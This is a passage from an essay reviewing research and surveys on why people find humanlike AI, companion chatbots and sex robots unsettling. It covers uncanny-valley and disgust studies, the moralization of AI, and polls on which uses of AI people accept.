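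Diekhof, Kastner and colleagues (2025), in *The uncanny valley effect and immune activation in virtual reality*, looked for a bodily response to infection. Their 66 participants approached virtual figures at a bus stop and stood close to each one for about 15 seconds, until it smiled. One group met cartoon figures, another met realistic ones, and a third met realistic figures with flaws such as crossed eyes, a twisted upper body and a smile that did not reach the eyes. The release of an antibody that helps protect against respiratory viruses more than doubled on average in the third group and hardly changed in the other two.

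So people's bodies may respond to an eerie figure as they would to a sick person. But participants whose antibodies rose more did not find the figures eerier or feel more anxious, so the experiment does not show that the immune response produces the feeling. The third group also started with the lowest average antibody level, and in a study this small, a chance difference like that can exaggerate a rise.

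Ferrey, Burleigh and Fenske (2015) offer a rival to the disease explanation. In *Stimulus-category competition, inhibition, and affective devaluation*, they argue that people classify a figure halfway between human and robot in two conflicting ways, and that suppressing one classification to settle on the other makes them dislike the figure. On this account, human likeness has no special role, and any picture that strongly suggests two things at once should have the same effect.

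Temperament seems to matter too. Sasaki, Ihaya and Yamada (2017), in *Avoidance of Novelty Contributes to the Uncanny Valley*, showed people blends of photographed faces and doll faces. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about inhibition in response to possible threats found some of the blends eerier. The researchers conclude that a tendency to avoid new and potentially threatening experiences contributes to the effect, which is close to the complaint that people merely dislike what is new.

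These explanations are hard to separate because they make many of the same predictions. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, asked 136 people to rate ten kinds of picture for eeriness and coldness, and compared the results with the predictions of nine families of theory. Threat avoidance, the family that includes the disease account, correctly predicted seven of the nine significant effects. Configural processing, which attributes the feeling to people's sensitivity to how a thing's parts are arranged, predicted eight, as did an extended version of the theory that odd features cause it. A difference of one effect is too small to decide between them, and the feeling may have more than one cause. *Understanding the Uncanny* found that robots repelled people both when the robots had features unusual for a robot and when it was unclear what the robots were.

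People's descriptions of the feeling sound more like unease than disgust. *The deviation-from-familiarity effect* reports that words such as "eerie," "creepy" and "strange" measure it effectively, and *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* calls fear the typical response to things that are nearly human. As the second title indicates, seeing something for a twentieth of a second is enough to produce the effect, and that is too little time to work out whether a robot's maker intends to exploit its owner.

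An eerie face is therefore poor evidence of danger to users. Two robots could run the same software, keep their owners talking for the same number of hours and differ only in how well their eyelids move. The one whose eyelids move less naturally would repel more people but be no more dangerous.

### Unease without a face

Mori's uncanny valley concerns how a machine looks and moves, so it can't explain why people recoil from a few lines of text. A 2012 study by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner suggests an explanation. They divide having a mind into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. In one of their experiments, people read a description of a supercomputer, without seeing a face. They found it more unnerving when the description credited it with feelings such as hunger and fear than when it credited it with planning and self-control. Gray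 and Wegner conclude that a machine that seems to feel unsettles people because they don't expect machines to feel. They also found that people were unnerved by a human being who could not feel.

People still seem to expect little feeling from machines. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated AI systems somewhat higher for planning and acting, between inanimate objects and ants. A chatbot that says it will be lonely tonight therefore breaks the expectation of little feeling much more than one that offers to plan a holiday. This fits the finding that British adults objected far more to claims of feeling than to stock polite phrases.

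*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people, designed to separate reactions to an AI system's independence from reactions to its feelings. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze came in and decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, the same breeze gave Corion intense pleasure. Other versions gave Corion both capacities or neither.

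Both descriptions made people see AI in general as more harmful. In the first two experiments, which tested autonomy and sentience separately, each raised the rating by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Across all four experiments, autonomy raised perceived threat more than sentience did. Sentience did more to make people attribute a mind to Corion and think that AI deserves moral consideration.

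This result need not contradict Gray and Wegner's, because the two studies measured different things. Gray and Wegner asked how unnerving a particular machine was, while Pauketat and colleagues asked whether AI may harm people, including future generations. Someone could easily find a weeping chatbot creepier than a self-directed one and still think the self-directed one more dangerous. If that is common, people will mostly feel uneasy about companions that claim feelings and fear harm from systems that act on their own.

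The experiments also found only a weak link between such reactions and people's views on policy. Reading about an autonomous Corion did not make people more willing to ban advanced AI. Reading about a sentient one did in the second experiment, but the effect was inconsistent across the series. Participants read only a single short description of an imaginary product, so a year of headlines or a relative's experience with a chatbot might have a larger effect.

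Neither study observed people talking with a real text-only companion, so the results may not apply to actual use. Unease at a description may not last through a month of friendly messages, and a real chatbot rarely begins by announcing that it is sentient.

### Looking for disgust itself

Researchers looking for disgust first found it in opposition to genetically modified food. In 2016 Scott and colleagues surveyed Americans and found that more than 70% of those who opposed such food wanted it banned no matter how large the benefits or how small the risks. People who scored higher on a disgust questionnaire were more likely to take that view. The finding appeared to show that disgust drives absolute opposition to at least one new technology.

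In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) suspected that the questionnaire was measuring something else. In ordinary English, "disgusting" can mean almost anything a person dislikes, including a rude remark or a late train. They gave 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania three surveys, three weeks apart. The first two covered seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or touching a stranger's bloody cut. In one, the students rated how disgusting each event was, and in the other they rated specific responses, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite, skin crawling and feeling creeped out. In the third survey, which looked unrelated, they said whether genetically modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research should face restrictions regardless of benefits and risks.

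The table gives correlations, which run from -1 to 1. A value of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly.

| What the researchers measured | Absolute opposition to genetically modified food | Absolute opposition to all three technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rating events "disgusting" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nausea, gagging and loss of appetite | 0.03 | -0.01 |
| Feeling creeped out | 0.25 | 0.23 |
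| Crawling skin | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Valuing moral purity | 0.35 | 0.46 |

Ratings of "disgusting" predicted opposition, as they had in the earlier research, and so did a tendency to feel creeped out, but a tendency to feel sick did not. The students also used "disgusting" loosely. Their ratings on that scale tracked nausea only slightly more closely than feeling creeped out, and the difference could be due to chance. A survey that finds people "disgusted" by AI companions may therefore have found little more than dislike.

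Royzman and colleagues define disgust as a response that stops people from eating something. Disgust also guards against infection through the skin, and the students whose skin crawled more easily were somewhat more opposed to genetically modified food, so on a wider definition disgust may play a small part in their opposition. The study measured how students respond to cockroaches and sores, not how they felt when they thought about nuclear power. All these links are weak. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's answers, while valuing purity, which is closer to a moral outlook than to a feeling, accounts for about 21% of the variation in opposition to all three technologies.

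Royzman and colleagues cite a survey of 1,341 people who associated creepiness with unpredictability, and some of the students confirmed that "creeped out" meant nervous about a possible threat. If the finding carries over to AI, someone who feels creeped out by a chatbot is reacting to not knowing what it will do, which is often reasonable with a new product. That reaction gives a regulator grounds to inquire into what the product does, but it doesn't indicate what the inquiry will find.

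### Sex robots and uploaded minds

Disgust at humanlike machines should be easiest to find when they are used for sex. For *Moral psychology of sex robots* (2020), Koverola, Drosinou and colleagues recruited 172 people in a Helsinki public library and then 260 in a university library. Each read a story about a traveller in 2035 who pays for an hour in a brothel staffed either by humans or by robots that customers cannot tell from humans. In both studies, readers condemned the traveller less for paying for a robot than for a human. In the larger study, the difference was nearly a point on a seven-point scale if the traveller was married, but no more than about a third of a point if single.

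The second study also measured sensitivity to three kinds of disgust: pathogen disgust (at infection and dirt), sexual disgust (at things such as overhearing strangers have sex) and moral disgust (at acts such as shoplifting). People more prone to pathogen disgust condemned married clients of human sex workers more harshly, but there was no such link for clients of robots. Sexual disgust predicted harsher judgements whether the sex worker was a human or a robot. Readers who felt disgust were therefore probably reacting to paid sex rather than to the android.

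The story may have suppressed some of the disgust it was meant to study, because readers never saw or touched a robot and, in one version, the traveller first checks that the brothel has impeccable hygiene. Koverola and colleagues also warn that their results don't extend to a companion robot kept at home. Readers who tolerate a single visit to a robot might still be appalled if someone married one.

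Many of the same researchers found a similar pattern for mind uploading, a technology that doesn't involve sex. In the four studies reported in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues gave 952 people stories about a scientist who transfers his consciousness out of his body. In one version, tiny machines replace his neurons one at a time until his body falls limp and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants with higher sexual disgust sensitivity and a stronger attachment to purity condemned the transfer more. It made no important difference whether the mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. According to the paper, Kass had openly appealed to his own disgust when he condemned such technology.

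Sexual disgust seems an odd predictor of opposition to a neuroscience procedure. Most likely, people who find casual sex disgusting tend to hold traditional views about what one may do with a body, and those views lead them to condemn the procedure. The questionnaire would then be measuring a moral outlook, much as the purity scale did among the Pennsylvania students, though these correlations can't show whether the disgust or the moral views came first. Participants' indifference to where the mind was moved also suggests that they objected to moving it at all, rather than to putting it into something that looks human.

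In a 2025 study by Madison Williams and colleagues, 371 adults rated how disgusting it was for a man or a woman to use a sex toy, an erotic chatbot or a sex robot (reported in Dolan 2025, *Researchers find reverse sexual double standard in sextech use*). They rated using robots as the most disgusting and using toys as the least, with chatbots in between. Average ratings were around or below the middle of the scale. The ranking might mean that disgust rises with human likeness, although the three also differ in price, size and familiarity.

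Participants of both sexes also found men more disgusting than women for using the same technology. The gap was widest for sex toys, the least humanlike of the three. A chatbot doesn't become more manipulative because its user is a man, so this part of the disgust cannot be a response to the product. Perhaps people think that men who use such products are more likely to be lonely or to mistreat partners, but that is a judgment of the user, and Nussbaum's worry about stigma applies. Williams and colleagues did not ask what kind of disgust people felt, and given the Pennsylvania study, some may have disapproved without feeling disgust.

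People judged humanlike machines favorably in the Finnish study and unfavorably in this one because the comparisons differed. A robot can seem like the option that exploits nobody when the alternative is a human sex worker, but it seems like a substitute for a partner when compared with a vibrator. When pollsters ask about AI lovers without saying what they would replace, each respondent has to supply a comparison.

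### Whether disgust changes moral judgement

Even where people do feel disgust, it may not be the reason they object. In four experiments published in 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues disgusted people with something unrelated, such as a foul smell or a filthy desk, and then asked them to judge moral scenarios. Disgusted participants judged more harshly, chiefly those who said they pay close attention to their bodily sensations. The results encouraged the view that disgust drives moral judgement, an influence that Kass could call wisdom and his critics could call contamination.

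Later research has found little or no effect. Royzman and colleagues summarize a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, which pooled more than fifty studies. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which means the typical disgusted participant was harsher than about 54% of the participants who were not disgusted, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. The difference disappeared once Landy and Goodwin adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Disgust that people only imagined had essentially no effect. Johnson and colleagues tested for the effect again in 2016 and found none, whether or not they accounted for personal traits that might have explained why only some people respond.

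The disgust in these experiments came from an unrelated source, so the results don't show whether disgust at a chatbot's own pleading shapes people's opinion of it. They do weaken a common criticism of public opinion, that queasiness from a film or a news photograph spills over into people's moral views about AI. People who condemn AI companions probably have some other basis for it.

### Opposition that ignores consequences

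That basis may be a moral conviction. People can disapprove of AI without feeling disgust, for example because they think its users are lazy. In four studies with 1,219 people in three countries, *A Costly Co-Pilot?* found that participants judged people who completed a task with AI to be less moral than people who did it unaided, because they seemed to have made less effort.

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues studied moralization, in which a preference becomes a conviction about right and wrong. They first measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, with the sharpest rise in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Headlines are evidence about journalists, who may moralize a subject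 more than their readers do.

The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about particular uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Few people opposed AI outright. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% did. Most of those opponents showed three signs of moral conviction:

- Consequence insensitivity: they would keep their objection even if the practice were safe and beneficial.
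- Quantity insensitivity: they thought a single case as objectionable as many.
- Universalism: they thought the practice wrong everywhere, whatever the local custom.

"Most opponents" can be a small part of the public. If more than half of the opponents of each use would ignore its consequences, that group makes up between 22% and 44% of the public for the most unpopular use and between 3% and 6% for the least unpopular. An earlier version of the preprint covered four uses and found such majorities only for art, companionship and legal work.

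People who objected to one use of AI, such as AI art, also tended to object to others, such as AI lawyers and AI romantic partners. A single latent factor, meaning one underlying attitude, explained people's answers better than separate judgements about each use did. Image generators don't simulate friendship, so much of the moral opposition to companion chatbots may be opposition to AI in general and have little to do with human likeness.

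But a single factor only explains why some people object more than others. People with different general attitudes can still agree on which uses are worst, and the gap between 6% and 44% shows that the public as a whole distinguishes between uses. A regulator who wants information about products should look at that gap.

Moral conviction also predicted behaviour. The researchers recontacted participants 75 and 573 days later and gave them a task in which using AI would help them. Each additional standard deviation in a person's earlier moralization score was associated with 42% lower AI use. The survey answers were more than posturing, since people gave up a benefit to avoid a tool they had condemned. However, the task involved using AI as a tool, so it doesn't measure how strongly people would resist an AI companion.

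### Whether an absolute objection is irrational

These opponents can seem unreasonable. They say that no benefit would change their minds, but when the researchers asked for reasons, they typically gave practical ones. Someone who complains about errors, hears that the errors are fixed and then raises a new complaint seems to be defending a gut reaction. An official who answered each complaint would keep getting new ones.

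People may also give the practical reasons to persuade others. Someone who thinks killing animals is wrong in itself may still bring up cholesterol with a meat-eater, because the meat-eater cares about it. Opponents of AI who expect others to dismiss talk of dignity have the same motive to talk about accuracy.

Insensitivity to consequences is not irrational in itself. Most people would oppose slavery even if an economist proved that it raised output. A defendant might insist on a human judge because someone should have to answer for the sentence, and showing that a machine makes fewer mistakes would not address that objection. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about moralization. The behavioural result can't settle that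 question, because people also refuse benefits on principle, as a vegetarian does when turning down a free steak.

A weakness of the survey question is that it asks people to suppose a product is safe and beneficial, which some may refuse to do. Anyone who has heard a company promise safety and then read about the lawsuits has reason to answer "still no." That answer would count as absolutism even though it expresses distrust. Consequences do seem to matter to many people. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) found that perceived risk and benefit both helped to predict which uses Americans accept, alongside qualities such as unnaturalness.

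A better test of principle is whether people apply it where no AI is involved. Someone who opposes companion chatbots because they sell pretended affection should have some objection to a person who charges lonely clients for the same pretence. Someone who objects to both probably holds a principle about affection, while someone who objects only to the chatbot needs to explain the difference. They may have a good answer, such as that one company can run the pretence on millions of people at once, but then their objection depends at least partly on quantity.

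A principled objection can be correct and still be no evidence of harm to users, because the person would object whether or not users came to harm. Counting such objections with everyone else's also makes the total weaker evidence of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quarter of the public objects to every companion chatbot. Among the rest, 30% object to a harmful one and 10% to a harmless one. Altogether, 47.5% object to the harmful chatbot and 32.5% to the harmless one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If a chatbot has a 20% chance of being harmful before anyone objects, an objection from a randomly chosen person raises that chance to about 27%. An objection from someone outside that quarter has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises it to about 43%.

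Pollsters could separate the two groups by asking each objector what finding, if any, would change their mind. An official looking for dangerous products should give most attention to people who can name such a finding. The others are making a moral argument, which lawmakers can weigh without waiting for clinical evidence.

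## What surveys show people object to

Aversion can help a regulator choose between designs only if some repel people more than others. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that far more people object to some uses of AI than to others, and other surveys show which uses. People seem to care more about the role a machine plays than about whether it looks human.

### Claimed feelings, relationships and manners

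The AI Security Institute's survey is a useful baseline because respondents answered it in March 2024, two months before OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o. The questions concerned only text chatbots. The table covers the 1,498 people whose answers the institute analysed, but does not show those who were neutral or did not know.

| Behaviour or practice | Stricter view | More relaxed view |
|---|---|---|
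| Producing sexually explicit material | 69% | 15% |
| Not making clear in customer service whether the agent is human or AI | 68% | 16% |
| Relationships between people and AI, even if they ease loneliness | 65% | 17% |
| Swearing or using slang | 64% | 19% |
| Expressing joy or loneliness | 61% | 19% |
| Being "funny and offbeat" | 48% | 22% |
| Behaving as realistically as possible | 46% | 31% |
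| Saying "happy to help" | 26% | 52% |

Respondents opposed chatbots swearing or using slang by about the same margin as they opposed chatbots expressing joy or loneliness, but swearing is unlikely to make anyone dependent on a chatbot. The opposition seems to come partly from a preference for businesslike machines. A regulator who ranked dangers by how many people object to them would treat bad language as seriously as simulated loneliness.

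People objected most firmly to relationships with AI. On every question about them, the most common of the seven possible answers was strong agreement with the sceptical view. On three of the four questions about mental states, it was "neither agree nor disagree / don't know." A figure such as the 61% against joy or loneliness combines strong, ordinary and partial disagreement, so it can include many people who don't feel strongly.

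Respondents were also more united in wanting a customer-service chatbot to identify itself than in opposing realistic conversation. A label would meet that demand without changing how the chatbot talks. It would not satisfy people who object to a relationship between a user and a chatbot even when the user knows what the chatbot is.

### Five qualities that predict disapproval

Eriksson and colleagues compared AI lovers with a much wider range of uses, from ordering groceries to launching missiles. They drew up 100 uses, 50 personal and 50 organizational, and showed each of 589 Americans a random 12 from one of the two lists. Participants marked whether they thought each use was risky, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it benefited someone or reduced accountability. They then rated how acceptable the use was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. About 70 people rated each use.

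| Use | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 | 0% | 60% | 1% | 19% |
| Deleting an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 4.75 | 15% | 17% | 14% | 54% |
| Romance with an AI through voice or text | 2.11 | 46% | 23% | 19% | 91% |
| Sex with an AI robot | 1.99 | 33% | 23% | 23% | 94% |
| Romance with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% |
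| An AI robot caring for children | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 11% | 78% |
| An AI deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons | 1.31 | 94% | 8% | 38% | 62% |

Romance with a robot and childcare by a robot received the same acceptability score for different reasons. Most people thought the childcare was risky. Fewer than half thought the romance was risky, but 97% called it unnatural, the highest figure for any of the 100 uses. An official who saw only the acceptability scores could easily mistake the aversion to robot lovers for a widespread fear of danger.

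On average, participants accepted deleting an AI companion that begged for its life. Reading about such a plea apparently doesn't move people much, though a plea from a companion they had talked to for a year might.

The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability. To get this figure, the researchers left out one use at a time, fitted a formula to the other 99 and compared its prediction with the actual rating of the use they had left out. Risk and benefit alone predicted only 69.6%, so people seem to be doing more than weighing dangers against advantages. The researchers also fitted a separate formula to the 40 personal uses that do not concern how people treat AI:

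acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risky + 2.72 × beneficial − 1.16 × dishonest − 1.59 × unnatural − 0.11 × reduces accountability

Each quality's value is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1. For romance with a robot, the formula gives 1.91, close to the actual 1.89, though the researchers had used that rating to fit the formula. It would give about 2.3 if nobody had thought the romance risky, and about 3.4 if nobody had thought it unnatural. The second figure is still below neutral because so few people saw any benefit. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because people also tend to see little benefit in the uses they call unnatural, so changing one perception would probably change the other.

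The 91.4% applies to average ratings. Individual ratings were much less predictable, with differences between the uses accounting for only 36.7% of the variation. The researchers had also chosen the five qualities from a list of twelve because those five predicted best in a pilot study, and 67 of the 100 uses came from that pilot.

### Whether the prediction is circular

Participants may have ticked qualities to express disapproval rather than to explain it. Someone who already dislikes the idea of AI lovers may tick "unnatural" and "dishonest" for that reason alone, and the formula would then be using one measure of disapproval to predict another. The worry is greatest for "unnatural," which many people use to mean "repugnant." Participants also ticked the qualities before they rated acceptability, so they may have chosen ratings to match their ticks.

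Eriksson and colleagues tested this by separating the people who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable, measuring each quality in both groups, and averaging the two results. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of a use's opponents and 50% of its supporters call it unnatural. Its score is then 70% regardless of how many opponents it has, so having more opponents doesn't by itself raise the score. Measured this way, the qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability.

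Some of the fall from 91.4% to 46.6% reflects noise rather than circularity. A very unpopular use has few supporters, so half of its score rests on a handful of people, which makes it harder to predict. The remaining 46.6% suggests that supporters and opponents partly agree about what each use is like. Across the uses, the two groups' views of riskiness correlated at 0.69 and their views of unnaturalness at 0.55. This doesn't prove that people perceive the qualities first and disapprove afterwards.

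They agreed much less about benefit, where the correlation was 0.20. If the same is true of companion chatbots, users and critics may disagree mainly about whether the chatbots benefit anyone. Researchers can study that question without first deciding what is natural.

People with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it. The correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in acceptance. It may arise because people who already like AI use it more.

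### Names, faces and bodies

People seem to object to romance with an AI far more than to its having a humanlike body. Acceptability ratings for a robot lover and for one that exists only as text or a voice differed by about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. The gap should be much larger if human appearance were the main problem.

Research on household robots also suggests that the role matters. For *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, Radka, Layne and Cakmak surveyed 76 people in the United States and Britain using two questionnaires. Participants saw AI-generated pictures of a humanoid robot and of more specialized machines helping older people with eight tasks. Of the 40 people who took the first questionnaire, 18 preferred a set of specialized robots overall, 15 preferred one humanoid and 7 were happy with either.

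Preferences depended heavily on the task. For vacuuming, 25 people chose the specialized machine and 8 the humanoid. For help with getting dressed, 22 chose the humanoid and 13 a robot arm. Dressing was the only task for which more than half preferred the humanoid, although a general revulsion at humanlike machines should have been strongest when the robot was touching someone's body.

Many objections to the humanoid robot were practical. People thought it was too bulky for simple jobs and feared it would drop someone on the stairs. Other participants described something closer to unease. One disliked its "eerie black blank face," and another said the face resembled a security camera and made them feel the robot was collecting family data. An inspector could check that worry by examining what the robot records. The blank black face is also one of the robot's least human features, and some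 participants preferred the models that looked more human.

Pictures may have made the robots too easy to accept, and so may the instructions, which said participants could assume the robots were extensively tested and approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Radka and colleagues separately describe a panel of six people with disabilities who already used robots at home. All six said they would not want a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks, and one called the idea "creepy." Six people are too few to generalize from, but they knew far better than the survey participants what it is like to need such help.

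Human names and cartoon faces may even attract people slightly. Rüth (2026), in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, had 180 people read short conversations with chatbots. Some chatbots had a human name, such as Flora, and a cartoon portrait, while others had a label such as ChatBotA. Participants were slightly more willing to use the humanlike ones. Most participants were young women, and Rüth recruited partly through online groups about chatbots, so the sample may have favoured the technology. Cartoon portraits are also too unlike real faces to test the uncanny valley.

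### Whether people expect harm

Pollsters have also asked directly whether people expect chatbots to do harm. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). The table omits respondents who said chatbots neither help nor hurt, or who did not answer.

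| Problem and respondents | Hurt more | Help more | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, all adults | 39% | 19% | 27% |
| Depression, all adults | 36% | 17% | 33% |
| Stress, all adults | 29% | 22% | 31% |
| Loneliness, ages 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% |
| Loneliness, ages 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% |
| Loneliness, ages 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% |
| Loneliness, ages 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% |
| Loneliness, White adults | 43% | 16% | 28% |
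| Loneliness, Hispanic adults | 35% | 23% | 26% |
| Loneliness, Black adults | 30% | 21% | 34% |
| Loneliness, Asian adults (English speakers) | 25% | 37% | 22% |

People who expected harm outnumbered those who expected help on all three problems, but they were never a majority. In the British survey, 65% opposed relationships with AI even if these eased loneliness. The surveys differ in country, date and question, and people can get support from a chatbot without having a relationship with it. Still, the gap between opposition and expected harm resembles the one in Eriksson and colleagues' results, where many more people found AI romance unnatural than found it risky. Much of the public's objection to AI companionship may not come from expecting harm.

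Young adults were the most likely to say that chatbots hurt lonely people, but they were also the most likely to have an opinion, and more than twice as likely as the oldest group to say that chatbots help. Among those who chose either help or hurt, the young were no more negative than the old, with 68% of adults under 30 choosing hurt, compared with 74% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults' answers may also reflect a broader pessimism about AI, since McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that they are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

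Asian adults were the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected chatbots to reduce loneliness than to worsen it. Kikuchi and colleagues link this to Asian adults' greater optimism about AI in general. The groups may use chatbots differently, but they were judging much the same products, so some of the difference probably comes from people's existing attitudes.

Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) found that Americans also credit chatbots with helping their productivity, knowledge and creativity. But that question was about the respondents themselves, whereas the one on loneliness was about other people, and people may judge their own habits more kindly. Many respondents were probably judging a use of AI they had never tried. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise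 of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. A third of those, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend.

Some of the public's greatest worries about AI have little to do with human likeness. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% of Americans expected AI to be bad for personal privacy over the next ten years and 58% expected it to be bad for jobs. The figure for mental health was 48%, in a survey a few months earlier. Medical research was the exception, with 57% expecting a good effect and 16% a bad one. A person who dislikes companion chatbots may therefore be worried about something every chatbot does, such as collecting data.

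### AI that might really feel

The British survey asked about chatbots that express feelings, whereas the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asks about AI that would actually have them. In its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023. Support was 66% in late 2024, the latest wave with published results (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The institute ran another wave in 2025 (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

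These figures may not measure aversion, since someone could support a ban out of disgust at sentient machines, fear that they might be dangerous, or concern that they might suffer. Compassion is a serious possibility. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 AIMS result in which 71% of Americans thought sentient AIs would deserve respectful treatment, although 85% thought AIs should remain subservient to humans.

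People who want to ban sentient AI object to creating machines that really feel, which is nearly the opposite of the counterfeit-signal argument's objection to displays of feeling with nothing behind them. A rule that stopped chatbots from saying they are lonely would address the objection to false displays but not the objection to sentient AI. In the 2024 survey, only 17% of people believed that sentient AI already existed, while 45% did not and 38% were unsure.

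### What polls cannot show

None of these surveys measured disgust. They asked whether people agreed with a statement, found a use acceptable or expected harm. The closest measures were the "unnatural" box in Eriksson and colleagues' survey and the comments that Radka and colleagues collected, where people could write "creepy". Adding the word "disgusting" to a questionnaire would not help much, because the Pennsylvania students used it for all kinds of dislike. Pollsters would need to ask about specific responses, such as nausea, fear or the wish to get away.

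Wording can also create or remove a majority. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a 2026 poll for Elon University that offered Americans two opposing statements. By 64% to 36%, they chose the one saying that AI will undermine our sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks" over the one saying that it will free people to find greater purpose. The shares add up to 100%, so the result shows no undecided respondents. The first statement also assumes that AI will replace people in most tasks.

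If Pew's respondents who were undecided or neutral about chatbots' effect on lonely people had to choose a side, and split in the same proportions as the rest, the share saying that chatbots hurt would have risen from 39% to 67%. A newspaper could report that two-thirds of Americans think chatbots harm lonely people, although nobody had changed their mind.

The AI Security Institute guarded against people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they read. It gave half the sample a statement that it is "OK" to insult a chatbot and the other half a statement that it is "wrong," then combined the answers. This method does not correct for people who have no opinion. The institute also left out 86 people who had answered "neither / don't know" to every question or did not know whether they had used a chatbot, so its published figures slightly understate how many people were undecided.

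Even people who give a definite answer may not hold a settled view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in early 2026 and again about four months later. Their two answers about AI's likely effect on the country correlated at 0.64, so the first accounted for only about 41% of the variation in the second. The share expecting a bad effect nationally hardly changed, from 42% to 39%, so many individual changes cancelled out. Opinions about companion chatbots could well be less stable, because many people have never used one.

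The source of the sample matters too. Eriksson and colleagues and Radka and colleagues both recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. When Pauketat and colleagues gave the 2024 AIMS survey to both a Prolific sample and a nationally representative one, the answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the representative sample. The Prolific sample also had more experience with the technology, as 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. But differences in experience and demographics did not reliably explain the differences in answers, so researchers can't correct for them simply by reweighting.

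Prolific users also saw less risk in AI, so the acceptability scores for AI lovers, though already low, may be too high. The ranking of uses is probably more reliable than the scores, because people who see less risk could still rank the same uses lowest.

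## Whether aversion fades with experience, and what fading would show

Many people who object to humanlike AI have never used it. If they are only reacting to something unfamiliar, their aversion should disappear after they use it. Experiments are the best way to test this because researchers decide who uses the AI, whereas existing users chose to use it, often because of how they already felt about it.

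### Experiments with chatbots

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of modern chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, and the others did not. Those who talked to it feared it less, enjoyed it more, and became more critical and realistic about what it could do. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones.

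So some fear of chatbots comes from unfamiliarity. But Schmidt and colleagues measured fear, not disgust, and a short conversation can show only that a chatbot isn't immediately alarming. It can't show what a year of nightly conversations would do.

A longer and more intimate experiment produced less change. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) describes 52 participants from a university in Singapore who talked to ChatGPT as a friend for five minutes a day over five days, and wrote a journal for five minutes a day over another five. They rated AI as more empathetic and lifelike after the conversations than after the journaling, but their general attitude to AI was no different. The design could have hidden a lasting change in attitude. Nobody measured attitudes before the experiment began, and about half the participants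 talked to ChatGPT first, so any lasting effect of the conversations would also have been present after their journaling.

Experience can also reduce people's liking for a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes an earlier study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and grew less drawn to it. In another study, people who used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot for social and emotional conversation grew more attached to them over five weeks. Mitsuku is older than ChatGPT, so perhaps the difference depends on how well the chatbot converses. If so, these changes in feeling would be little evidence of whether either kind of chatbot is safe.

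### Repeated meetings with near-human robots

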